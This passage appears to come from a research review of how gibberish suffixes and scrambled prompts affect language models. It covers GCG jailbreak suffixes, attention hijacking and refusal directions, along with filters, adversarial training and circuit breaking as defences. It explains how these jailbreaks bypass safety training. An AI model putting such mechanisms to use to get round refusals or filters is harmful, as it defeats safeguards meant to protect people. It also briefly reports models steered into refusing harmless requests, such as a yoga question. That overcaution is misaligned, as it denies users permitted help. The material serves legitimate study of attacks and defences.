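The first test set has 100 short statements that GPT-3.5 wrote about fictional companies and people, so a model can't answer the questions from memory. The second has 100 of the easier problems from GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems, where a model has to work out what each number refers to. In both tests, Duan and colleagues scrambled the statement or the story in the problem but asked the question in normal English.

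The control was the search's starting point, the shuffled words with exclamation marks. A model that only picked out keywords should do at least as well on this control as on the scrambled text, because the control still contains every original word. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | Facts: original | Facts: scrambled | Facts: shuffled | Sums: original | Sums: scrambled | Sums: shuffled |
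|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (used in search) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Vicuna-7B (used in search) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
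| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Average of the five models not used in the search | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

On the five models not used in the search, the scrambled text did much better than the control in both tests. It recovered about 60% of the accuracy lost by shuffling on the facts and about 45% on the sums. These strings therefore transfer far more reliably than suffixes that remove refusals. The two search models did worse on the scrambled sums than the average of the other five. They also did worse on the original stories, so they are probably weaker at arithmetic.

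The results depend somewhat on the format. When Duan and colleagues sent the text in one message and the question in the next, Llama-3-8B improved from 0.29 to 0.51 on the shuffled facts and from 0.63 to 0.84 on the scrambled ones. With this format, the five models averaged 0.51 on the sums with scrambled text and 0.33 with the control, a smaller gap than before.

Another of their comparisons is less fair. They deleted the 30% of tokens in each story that had the least influence on the model and left the rest in order. Four models then solved at most 25% of the sums, compared with 41% to 75% on the scrambled versions. But in their example, a story about starfish, this removed one of the three numbers, so nobody could have solved it.

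### Base models and training on scrambled instructions

Chat models might cope with noise because post-training taught them to handle badly typed requests. To test this, Duan and colleagues also gave the sums to the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, after a few solved examples in normal English to show the format. With eight examples, the base models solved 38% and 42% of the scrambled sums, compared with 71% and 87% of the original ones. The chat versions had solved 42% and 50% of the scrambled sums without examples, so much of the ability to read such text seems to come from pretraining. However, Duan and colleagues did not run a shuffled control on the base models, so it is unclear how much the search helped them beyond preserving some of the words.

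The researchers then used scrambled text for training. They took LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, had GPT-4 shorten the instructions, and searched for a scrambled version of each. They fine-tuned one copy of each of three base models on the scrambled instructions with the normal answers, and another copy on the readable instructions. GPT-4o judged which copy gave better answers to new, ordinary requests. The models trained on scrambled instructions won 49.78% of the time for Llama-3-8B, 47.13% for Gemma-2-9B and 52.22% for Llama-3-70B. The average is 49.71%, almost even, although the paper also gives it as 48.82% in one place.

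Performance after training on scrambled instructions is weaker evidence of reading than it looks, because a model can learn a good deal about answering requests from the answers alone. On MixEval, a collection of questions with known answers, Gemma-2-9B scored 0.605 after training on either readable or scrambled instructions, and 0.582 after training on answers with no instructions. The gap was larger for Llama-3-70B, which scored 0.748 with scrambled instructions and 0.631 with none. The scrambled instructions therefore seem to have helped at least the largest model.

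Another training experiment gives clearer evidence that the strings have something in common, because training on some helped models solve others. Duan and colleagues scrambled 1,333 GSM8K training problems and 654 test problems. Models trained on the scrambled problems solved 31.8% of the scrambled test problems on average, compared with 20.6% for models trained on the readable versions. The models may simply have learned patterns that this search program tends to produce, such as added scraps of computer code, and a person might also improve with practice.

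### Bugs or features

The study's title refers to an older debate about images. Many researchers had thought that the tiny changes that mislead an image classifier exploited bugs, meaning accidents of the network or its training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the changes often exploit patterns that help to recognize objects but that people cannot see.

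They define a feature as a function f that turns an input x into a number. If the two classes have labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful when the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the most damaging small change to each input. Suppose a faint texture gives f = +1 for 90% of cat pictures and −1 for 90% of dog pictures, and the opposite value for the rest. The average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the texture is useful. But if an invisible change to the pixels can always reverse the value, the worst-case average is −1, so the texture is not robust, although a classifier trained only for accuracy will still use it.

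To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered small photographs of ten kinds of object so that a classifier mistook them for another kind. They then labelled each photograph with the mistake, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". When the researchers chose the new labels at random, a new classifier trained only on these pictures got 63.3% of ordinary test pictures right. When they gave each kind of object its own fixed wrong label, the new classifier got 43.7% right. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original pictures gave 95.3%. The 43.7% is the more striking result, because a classifier that had learned what people see in the altered pictures would have given wrong answers on the ordinary ones. The new classifier must have learned from patterns that people cannot see.

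This account also explains why such changes transfer, since classifiers trained on similar pictures tend to learn the same hidden patterns. But Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some misleading changes do not use these patterns, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are as useful as ordinary image features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) use transfer to separate the two cases. They train more copies of a network from different random starting points and check whether an altered picture also changes the copies' answers. If it does not, they call it an "adversarial bug", a blind spot of one network. After slight rotation, cropping or recolouring, the network correctly classified about 86% of the pictures they had designed not to transfer, but it still misclassified about 95% of ordinary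 adversarial pictures.

By this test, the scrambled strings are not bugs of a single model, although the search favoured transfer by using two models. But many of the original words are still visible in the strings and point to the right answer, whereas the visible content of the altered photographs pointed to the wrong label and so could not explain the classifier's success. Duan and colleagues write that the search "inevitably" leaves such words in the strings. When they barred the original words from the search, performance was much worse. Their results show that the strings carry usable information, but not that this information is hidden from people.

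In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) use "feature" to mean the effect a suffix has on a model's answer. Using only harmless examples, they optimized suffixes to give answers a particular style or format, and the suffixes usually had the same effect on new requests. Some of them also weakened refusals, but this varied considerably with the style and the model. Some suffixes optimized to remove refusals also gave harmless answers a recognizable style.

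Zhao and colleagues conclude that suffixes may work by activating a strong but ordinary tendency that overrides the refusal. This fits the idea that a suffix pushes a model toward a familiar kind of text. But not every suffix produced a visible style, and the researchers acknowledge that those suffixes may have features they failed to recognize, which makes the general claim hard to refute. They also looked mainly for features that people can identify, whereas the experiment with mislabelled photographs was about features that people cannot see.

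### What a patient reader could recover

People can read some of the scrambled texts without much difficulty. One original sentence was "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative", and its scrambled version contains 'EcoGardenslaz proceeded thus,- sust "able deix um nouvelles packstoff launchedierteutabetLng initiative'. This keeps the company's name, "launched", "initiative" and most of "sustainable", while "nouvelles" is French for "new" and "packstoff" resembles a German word for packaging material. A patient reader with some French and German could recover nearly the whole sentence, and anyone could answer a question about which company it was.

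Other examples have lost information. In the scrambled statement that the share price of GoldMine Inc. rose by 20% last week, "stock", "price", "last", "week" and "20%" are still recognizable, but "increased" is not. A reader could guess that the price had changed, but would have little reason to think it rose rather than fell.

The arithmetic stories are harder still. In the starfish story, Carly collects seven starfish with 5 arms each and one with 14, which makes 49 arms. The scrambled version keeps all three numbers but puts 14 directly before "starfish". A reader who worked out that several starfish had the same number of arms and one had a different number could still get 49, 77 or 103, depending on how they assigned the numbers. Knowing that starfish usually have five arms would rule out 103. A model can use such knowledge too, and some of the stories may have been in its training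 data, since they come from a public benchmark.

The models apparently rely on much the same clues. When Duan and colleagues removed tokens one at a time, removing those from the original text generally affected Llama-3-8B more than removing the others. They also found that a model's internal representation of a scrambled text became much more like that of the original once the words of the question appeared. A person would probably also find the text easier to decipher after reading the question. But the shuffled control also had keywords and a helpful question, so these cannot explain the scrambled text's advantage over it. The search must have added information about how the words fit together. Some of it may be visible, such as a better word order or a foreign synonym, and some may be in tokens that mean nothing to a person.

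If part of the information is hidden from people, the models are reading something that no person could, which would count against the bound on ability. It would count less against the bound on response, because a person who understood the text would answer "EcoGardens", whereas nobody would give the pancake recipe in the earlier example.

Duan and colleagues call the strings incomprehensible to humans, but they report no test with human readers, and no published study seems to have given people the same task. Researchers could easily test this by giving people the scrambled and shuffled texts with the same questions and plenty of time. If people also did much better on the scrambled texts than on the shuffled ones, that would show that they can see the extra information in the scrambled texts.

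In the closest older experiments, people did badly on damaged text that models still answered correctly, but in both cases the researchers had selected the text to suit the model. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Feng, Wallace and colleagues removed words from reading-comprehension questions for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. One question about how Tesla spent an investor's money shrank to the single word "did". On 200 questions that the model had answered correctly, the cuts lowered people's score from 80.58 to 31.72 out of 100, while the model's answers stayed the same by design. In *UnNatural Language Inference* (2021), two experts read 200 pairs of sentences with shuffled words and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They got 58.1% and 37.8% right, where guessing would give about 33%.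 The language model RoBERTa got them all right, but only because the researchers had picked pairs it got right.

A more recent comparison avoids this kind of selection. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro compress ten long passages into a dense mixture of languages, abbreviations and symbols, intended only for other models. University students answered multiple-choice questions less accurately from the compressed text than from the original, while Gemini remained highly accurate. But the test had only 30 questions, and Gemini was reading text it had written itself. The students may also have struggled because they did not know all the languages, in which case the result would not show that the text is unreadable to people in general.

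## What a suffix does inside the model

With an open model, researchers can record every number the model computes as it processes a suffix, then change some of those numbers and check whether the answer changes. For suffixes from greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), these experiments point to a handful of tokens that neither the user nor the attacker writes.

### The tokens just before the answer

All the models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the token's residual stream. The list starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds to it in two steps. Attention adds information from other tokens, and then a small network adds the result of a calculation on that token alone. After the last layer, the list at the final position determines the probabilities for the next token.

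Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens, and a token can receive information only from earlier tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. A head gives each available token a weight between 0 and 1, multiplies a transformed copy of that token's list of numbers by the weight, and adds up the results.

Chat software also wraps each message in a template. If someone asks the weather model about tomorrow and adds a suffix, the model receives a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, the suffix, and then a few template tokens that end the user's turn and open the assistant's. The model computes the first word of its answer at the last of these tokens, so the suffix can affect that word only through them, although it can affect later words directly.

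The tokens that open the assistant's turn also carry a clear signal about harmful content. When *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted them partway through an answer, the model's activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless text much better than its activations at the last word it had written.

### Blocking and restoring the effect

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) did the most thorough study of suffixes, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, working mainly with the chat version of Gemma2-2B. They ran 300 GCG searches, each for a single harmful request, and also kept strings from intermediate steps, which gave them 1,200 suffixes. They combined each suffix with each of 741 requests, making nearly 900,000 prompts, and had a classifier grade the answers from 0 to 1, counting 0.65 or higher as a success. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests,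 and the strongest on 20% to 60%, even though each search had used only one request.

In the first experiment, the researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to one later group of tokens at a time, in every layer. When they blocked the path to the template tokens, almost every attack failed. Blocking other paths, such as the one from the suffix to the opening of the answer, only occasionally made an attack fail.

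GCG optimizes the suffix to produce an agreeing opening, so the result might mean only that the model no longer began by agreeing. To check this, they supplied the opening themselves and blocked the same path again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed, so information that passes from the suffix through the template tokens also affects what the model writes after it has agreed.

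The second experiment did the reverse. Ben-Tov and colleagues formed 300 pairs, each with one failed and one successful attack for the same request. They reran the failed prompt but replaced the attention output at the template tokens with the output from the successful case. The model then complied in most cases, although its prompt still contained the failed suffix. Copying the output for the answer's first few tokens too raised the success rate slightly, and copying more added little.

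The experiment copied the whole attention output, which includes information from the request and earlier template tokens as well as from the suffix. It therefore shows that the state of the template tokens is usually enough to make the attack succeed, but not that the suffix's contribution to that state would be enough alone.

### How much the suffix contributes

Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score to measure that contribution. The attention output at the last template token in each layer is a sum of contributions from all the available tokens. The score for a group of tokens is the component of its contribution in the direction of the total, divided by the total's length. The scores of all the tokens add up to 1.

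Suppose the lists have only two numbers. The suffix contributes (7, 2), the question (1, −3) and the template (2, 1), so the total is (10, 0). The second numbers cancel out, so each part's score is its first number divided by 10. The suffix scores 0.7, the question 0.1 and the template 0.2.

In one example with a harmful request, the influence of the request began to fade after about layer 7, and the suffix dominated after about layer 15. With a row of exclamation marks in place of the suffix, this did not happen. The researchers then compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds of text of about the same length, each added to the same 30 requests:

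- random words or characters
- irrelevant facts
- instructions about style
- forceful instructions to begin with something harmless, such as a greeting
- forceful instructions to begin by agreeing and to cooperate

Averaged over the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other kinds of suffix. This ratio compares suffixes with each other, not with the request. GCG suffixes also lowered the request's own score much more than the other suffixes did. The comparison with the forceful instructions is the most informative, because those are also meant to override the request, but a person could read them. It suggests that GCG suffixes do more than imitate an emphatic order.

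If dominance explains why suffixes work, suffixes that work on many requests should have more of it. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this with 350 suffixes. In layer 20, one of the layers with the strongest relationship, the rank correlation between average dominance and universality was 0.55. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the highest correlation was 0.62. The relationship also held when they used only cases in which the model had refused, so high dominance is not just a by-product of success. But these correlations leave much of the variation in universality unexplained. The most universal suffixes all had very high dominance, but other suffixes with high dominance worked on fewer requests.

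They also tried weakening the mechanism. For each prompt, they took the largest 1% of attention weights from the user's message to the template tokens and reduced their effect to a tenth. This can be done without knowing which part of the message is the suffix. They tested it on 1,500 prompts per model, chosen so that about 60% of the attacks worked beforehand. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. All figures are percentages, before and after the change.

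| Model | Attack success | MMLU | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0 → 9.3 | 56.7 → 55.7 | 65.6 → 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 → 16.3 | 57.5 → 56.9 | 35.2 → 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0 → 23.7 | 67.3 → 66.7 | 54.3 → 52.7 |

Attack success fell by more than half on every model, with little loss of ability. This is good causal evidence that the suffixes depended on a few strong attention links. It is weaker evidence that the change would work as a defence, because the suffixes came from searches on the unchanged models.

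### Gibberish before the request

The account may apply only to gibberish at the end of a message. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG on five chat models, placing the optimized tokens either before or after the request. Neither position was consistently better. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with a suffix and 35% with a prefix.

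They then looked at attention in successful attacks. With a suffix, the later layers gave more attention to the gibberish than to the request, as in the study by Ben-Tov and colleagues. With a prefix, only the earlier layers did so, and most layers gave more attention to the request. An attack can therefore succeed without drawing attention away from the request in the later layers.

The two studies measured slightly different things. Eddoubi and colleagues averaged attention weights from the words of the agreeing opening, while the dominance score measures contributions to the last template token. Information also moves only forward through the prompt, which may also explain part of the difference in results. A suffix comes after the request, so it cannot change the model's representation of the request and has to compete with it for influence on the template tokens. A prefix can change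 that representation, and could then influence the template tokens through the request. Nobody has tested this explanation by blocking the path from a prefix to the request.

### A direction that controls refusal

The attention experiments show where a suffix acts, but not what it changes. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, had already found a likely answer in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the residual stream at every layer and template token, once over 128 harmful requests and once over 128 harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages. They then kept the difference that controlled refusal best.

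Suppose the weather model's list at the last template token has two numbers, which average (5, 2) after questions about the weather and (1, 2) after other questions. The difference is (4, 0), so only the first number indicates refusal.

When the researchers removed this direction from all of a model's lists, the model mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the model refused harmless ones. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, a Gemma model replied that it could not give this information because yoga can be dangerous. The researchers changed only this direction, so the change caused both effects.

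Arditi and colleagues then examined one adversarial suffix on the smallest of the models, Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with random tokens of the same length. The refusal signal was strong for the plain requests and for those with random tokens, but with the adversarial suffix it fell to about the level of harmless requests. The eight attention heads that normally contributed most to the signal now contributed much less, and their attention had moved from the request to the suffix. This connects the two accounts, because the suffix takes the place of the request as the source of information for the heads that produce the refusal signal.

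Ball and colleagues found the same pattern in their 10,000 suffixes for each of four models, so it isn't limited to the one suffix and one model described above. They measured how far each suffix pushed the model's state against the refusal direction and how far it moved the state sideways. In the example above, a suffix that changes (5, 2) to (1.5, 6) pushes by 3.5 and moves the state sideways by 4. A stronger push made success on new requests more likely in all four models. Holding the other measures at their average, a push one standard deviation stronger multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and by 21 to 37 on the other models. Sideways movement had a smaller effect, which was positive in some models and negative in others.

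Part of the relationship between a weaker refusal signal and compliance is almost true by definition. Researchers measure the signal just before the model answers, so a suffix that prevents a refusal should already have reduced the signal by then. To show that this reduction causes the compliance, they have to restore the signal and check whether the model refuses again.

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) did this with more directions in *From Stories to Features*. They had language models write matching stories about 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honest goal pursuit and cheating for a reward, and took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story as each pair's direction. Before the models had written anything, GCG suffixes moved the state of the last template token towards concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets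 in three chat models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. On Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling requests in cipher. That would fit a model that treats the gibberish as a coded message, but Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a strong reading for one concept can come from a related one.

They then steered the models in the opposite direction while the models answered. On Qwen3-8B, the average harmfulness score fell from 0.527 to 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering in random directions also lowered it, but only to 0.377, perhaps because any disturbance can stop a fragile suffix from working. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell from 0.340 to 0.201, compared with 0.332 for random directions. The models still answered almost all harmless requests.

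### One direction or several

Later work suggests that more than one direction can control refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark study of safety in several languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, unclear questions and tasks the model cannot do. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Yet adding any of them increased refusal in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. For a suffix, this shared effect probably matters more than the number of directions.

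It is less clear whether a suffix also weakens the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates a harmfulness direction, measured at the end of the user's request, from the refusal direction, measured at the template tokens. The paper tested three kinds of attack other than suffixes. Prompts that assigned the model a persona weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. Prompts that reworded the request did the reverse, and requests disguised as computer code weakened both. With the first two kinds, both signals were strong while the model wrote its harmful answer, but too late to stop it.

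Chua and colleagues left out GCG because Arditi and colleagues had already analyzed it. Arditi and colleagues found that suffixes changed a model's representation of refusal, but they mention an earlier study in which suffixes hardly changed the representation of harmfulness. The two findings are compatible if a suffix removes the refusal but the model still recognizes the harm.

The clerk who must not discuss the weather might give a forecast because noise hid what the question was about. It would be much stranger for a person to understand the question and give the forecast because of the noise.

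There is also some evidence against the idea that attacks work by suppressing safety signals. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) traced how features inside Llama-2-7B-Chat influence one another. In their main experiment, an attack's success was related to changes in the paths between features (a correlation of 0.46) but not to the number of suppressed features. This is weak evidence about suffixes, because the attacks were ordinary readable prompts and only 4 of 30 succeeded.

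### Why changing the first few words is enough

A suffix acts on a few tokens before the answer, yet it changes answers hundreds of words long. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* helps explain this by comparing aligned models with their pretrained versions on harmful answers, one token at a time. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, the two versions' token probabilities differed far more over the first few tokens than later.

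Suppose that, before post-training, the weather model begins its reply with "Sure" half the time and then gives a forecast with probability 0.9, so the probability that it does both is 0.45. If post-training lowers the probability of "Sure" to 0.001 and changes nothing else, that figure drops to 0.0009, and the model seems to have learned its rule. But anything that raises the probability of "Sure" back to 0.5 also returns that figure to 0.45.

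Training rarely teaches a model to refuse after it has started to comply. People who write example answers do not usually start to comply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never starts to comply, so there are almost no such responses to correct.

Pretrained models can already continue a refusal once it has been started for them. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When researchers started its answers with a short refusal such as "I cannot fulfill", the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the wording. For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1% and 14%. Post-training can therefore make a model look safe just by making such openings likely.

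The researchers also tested training that reaches deeper into a response. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples, many of which began with part of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. Before this training, the model continued a harmful answer 42% of the time when given its first five tokens, and 57% of the time when given its first forty. Afterwards, it did so less than 5% of the time. GCG's success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench, and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another set of requests.

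The smaller effect on GCG suggests that a suffix does more than supply the first words, which agrees with the blocking experiment.

### Pretraining or refusal training

Post-training produces most of what the suffix removes. A pretrained model has had little or no practice with the chat template, so the template tokens' role in refusal must come largely from later training. The same goes for the habit of opening with a refusal. The experiment with deeper training supports this, because the researchers changed only post-training and GCG then succeeded much less often.

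The way a suffix removes a refusal may predate safety training. Attention heads acquire most of their abilities in pretraining, and gibberish can also steer models that have had no safety training. In the Pythia models, the last token mattered most in both gibberish and ordinary prompts, so an influential ending is not in itself abnormal. GCG suffixes are abnormal because they influence the model more than ordinary text of the same length in the same position.

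Ben-Tov and colleagues tested only aligned models, so nobody knows whether that imbalance exists before post-training. One could search for gibberish that makes a pretrained model write a harmless sentence, then compare the gibberish's dominance score with that of a normal prompt that produces the same sentence. If the gibberish scored much higher, the cause would lie in pretraining, and the result would be evidence against the model being a good imitator of human readers. If the scores were similar, the imbalance would look more like a weakness of the heads that produce refusals.

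The models are also small. Ben-Tov and colleagues used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest model in any of these suffix experiments was the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna that Ball and colleagues tested. Arditi and colleagues found refusal directions in models with up to 72 billion parameters, and Chua and colleagues extended their analysis to models with 70 and 72 billion, but neither group traced a suffix through a model that large. The same mechanism may exist in larger models, but the evidence so far does not show this.

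## How far filters and newer training have reduced the effect

Most of the success rates so far come from small models from 2023 and 2024. Developers can lower these rates by putting a filter in front of the model, so that it never receives the suffix, or by training the model until the suffix no longer changes its answer. A user may not notice the difference, but a filter doesn't change the model itself. Only a change in the model's own response is evidence about whether training can produce an imitator that answers gibberish as a person would.

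### Filters and rewriting in 2023

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested several simple defences against 20-token suffixes that GCG had found on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B. The simplest was a perplexity filter. A message of n tokens passes if its average loss is below a threshold T:

(1/n) Σ −log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) < T.

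T was the highest value of any plain request in AdvBench, so all the plain requests passed. A second version checked every stretch of ten tokens separately. Across five chat models, the first version let through at most 1% of the requests with a suffix, and the second let through none.

Gibberish is easy to flag because language models are best at estimating how likely a text is. If an ordinary question has an average loss of 3 per token and a suffix has an average loss of 10, their perplexities are about 20 and 22,000. GCG does not penalize unlikely strings, and with the search methods of 2023 it was very hard to find strings that were both effective and low in perplexity.

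The filter can use the same model that the suffix attacks. The model correctly gives the suffix a tiny probability, because hardly anyone would write such text, but it complies anyway. The program that generates the answer doesn't use that probability, so the filter checks it in a separate step.

The filters also flagged some normal messages. The first version flagged 6% of everyday instructions on average and the second flagged 9%, with a high of 16% on Guanaco. Jain and colleagues thought this was too many to reject outright and suggested passing flagged messages to other defences.

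Another defence had ChatGPT paraphrase each message before the model received it. The attack's success rate fell from 79% to 5% on Vicuna and from 96% to 33% on Guanaco, close to the rates for requests without a suffix (5% and 31%). On Alpaca-7B, it fell only from 96% to 88%, but Alpaca already answered 95% of requests without a suffix. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of normal answers by 10% to 15%.

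A milder defence kept the text but randomly split some words into smaller tokens, such as "studying" into "study" and "ing". The attack's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but did not fall on Falcon-7B. Because the splitting leaves every letter unchanged, part of the suffix's effect on those first two models depended on how the software divides text into tokens, which has no counterpart in human reading. The splitting also made Vicuna's and Guanaco's answers to ordinary prompts somewhat worse.

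### Training the model to resist

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training data, paired with the responses the model should have given. In 2023, finding a single suffix could take hours, so Jain and colleagues trained models on harmful prompts written by people instead. Optimized suffixes still succeeded against these models at least 95% of the time. Because the training included no optimized strings, this result is weak evidence of what training on them could achieve.

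In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues trained models on optimized strings. They worked mainly with classifiers built from language models, such as spam detectors, because a successful attack on a classifier is easy to identify. In each round, they used GCG to attack 200 more texts, then trained the model on a mixture of attacked and normal texts. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds reduced it to below 5%. Accuracy on normal texts usually stayed the same or improved.

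These models learned to resist most strings of the kind they had trained on, but not gibberish in general. During training, GCG had always put its string at the end of the text. When it put the string slightly earlier, the larger models kept most of their resistance, but no model reliably resisted a string at the beginning. A person who had learned to ignore junk at the end of an email would also ignore it at the top. Attackers also kept an advantage at every model size, since attacks succeeded more often when both sides doubled their computing power. The advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think it could eventually pass to the defenders.

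Newer methods avoid the slow search for strings. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes two of them, latent adversarial training and circuit breaking. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal activations to produce unwanted behaviour, and trains the model to behave well regardless. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) offers a version that needs less computation, so far tested only on classifiers. Circuit breaking changes the activations that harmful text produces until they point in an unrelated direction, while keeping those for harmless text the same.

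Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared circuit breaking with filters in *SoK*, a survey with its own experiments. One of their attacks combined an automatic search with readable text. On a Mistral and a Llama model, two filters reduced this attack's success by 99% to 100%, and circuit breaking reduced it by about 90%. Unlike the filters, circuit breaking changes the model, but it teaches the model about harmful content rather than about gibberish. A model with this training might still write an encyclopedia sentence after a nonsense prompt.

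*Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It changed how a language model learns to predict text, then used GCG to search for strings that would make the model produce the next line of a story. The attack succeeded less often on every version with the new training than on the ordinary model, but the strings it found were still meaningless. Better training can apparently make a text predictor less sensitive to gibberish even when refusals play no part, though this method did not eliminate the problem.

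A developer can also monitor a model's internal state as it writes. *Any-Depth Alignment* did this every 25 tokens on Gemma-2-9B, without changing the model's parameters, and reduced the success rate of four attacks, including GCG, from over 50% to 2%. Even after an attack had made the model start a harmful answer, its activations still indicated that the text was harmful. The same paper reports that training Llama-2 to refuse partway through an answer also made it refuse more harmless requests.

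Stronger searches, including some that AI agents designed in 2026, still defeat some defended open models, according to *Claudini* (2026).

### Model size and generation

Larger models are more robust in some cases but not others. Before any adversarial training, GCG succeeded almost every time on Howe and colleagues' smallest classifier of film reviews, and less than 20% of the time on the largest. But in spam detection, making the model more than fifty times larger increased the attack's success. Size helped more consistently in chat models with safety training. Each larger Qwen2.5 model, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, resisted harmful requests with suffixes better than the one before. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the safety training, because larger models learn more from each example.

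*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* found that GCG succeeded much less often on larger models. As judged by GPT-4o, it succeeded on 62.6% of AdvBench requests with Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% with Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. The paper attributes the decline to size, but the models come from three developers and also differ in training. Each run tested only about 20,000 strings, compared with 256,000 in the original experiments, so the 4% may partly reflect a weak attack. The rate on GPT-OSS-20B rose to 12.3% when the requests were for harmful code, perhaps because the purpose of code is harder to recognize.

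*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest comparison between model generations. It reports results from running GCG on two models from 2023 and on Qwen3-8B, from 2025, with 50 requests and three ways of judging the answers. The first is a keyword check for refusal phrases, like the one Zou and colleagues used. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. The third is a larger Qwen3 model, which is also used to assess how specific and convincing the answer is. The table gives success rates in percent, first for the plain request and then for the request with a suffix.

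| Model | Keyword check | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 → 34 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 18 |
| Vicuna-7B | 30 → 90 | 4 → 36 | 24 → 34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 → 74 | 0 → 24 | 0 → 28 |

The effect also occurs in models newer than 2023. Qwen3-8B was more vulnerable than Llama-2-7B according to all three judges, although it is two years newer. The rates are uncertain because 28% of 50 requests is only 14 answers, and the keyword check gives far higher rates than the other two judges.

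Nguyen and colleagues also gave Llama-2 each plain request 100 times, with no suffix. For half of the requests, the Qwen3 judge rated at least one answer a success. Some harmful answers therefore have a small probability even without a suffix, as one would expect if safety training makes them rare but doesn't remove them. A suffix may often make such answers more likely rather than create a new kind of response.

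Results for much larger models vary even more. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the attack that combined a search with readable text succeeded on 91% to 97% of requests with four older models, but on at most 5% with o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max. It succeeded on 99% with DeepSeek-v3 and 95% with Qwen3-235B, which are also recent and very large. Xu and colleagues attribute the low rates to safety training, including training to reason about safety rules before answering. However, all four robust models are closed, while DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen3-235B are open. Outsiders cannot run the full search on a closed model, and its developer may filter messages before or after the model processes them, so the results do not show how much the models themselves have improved.

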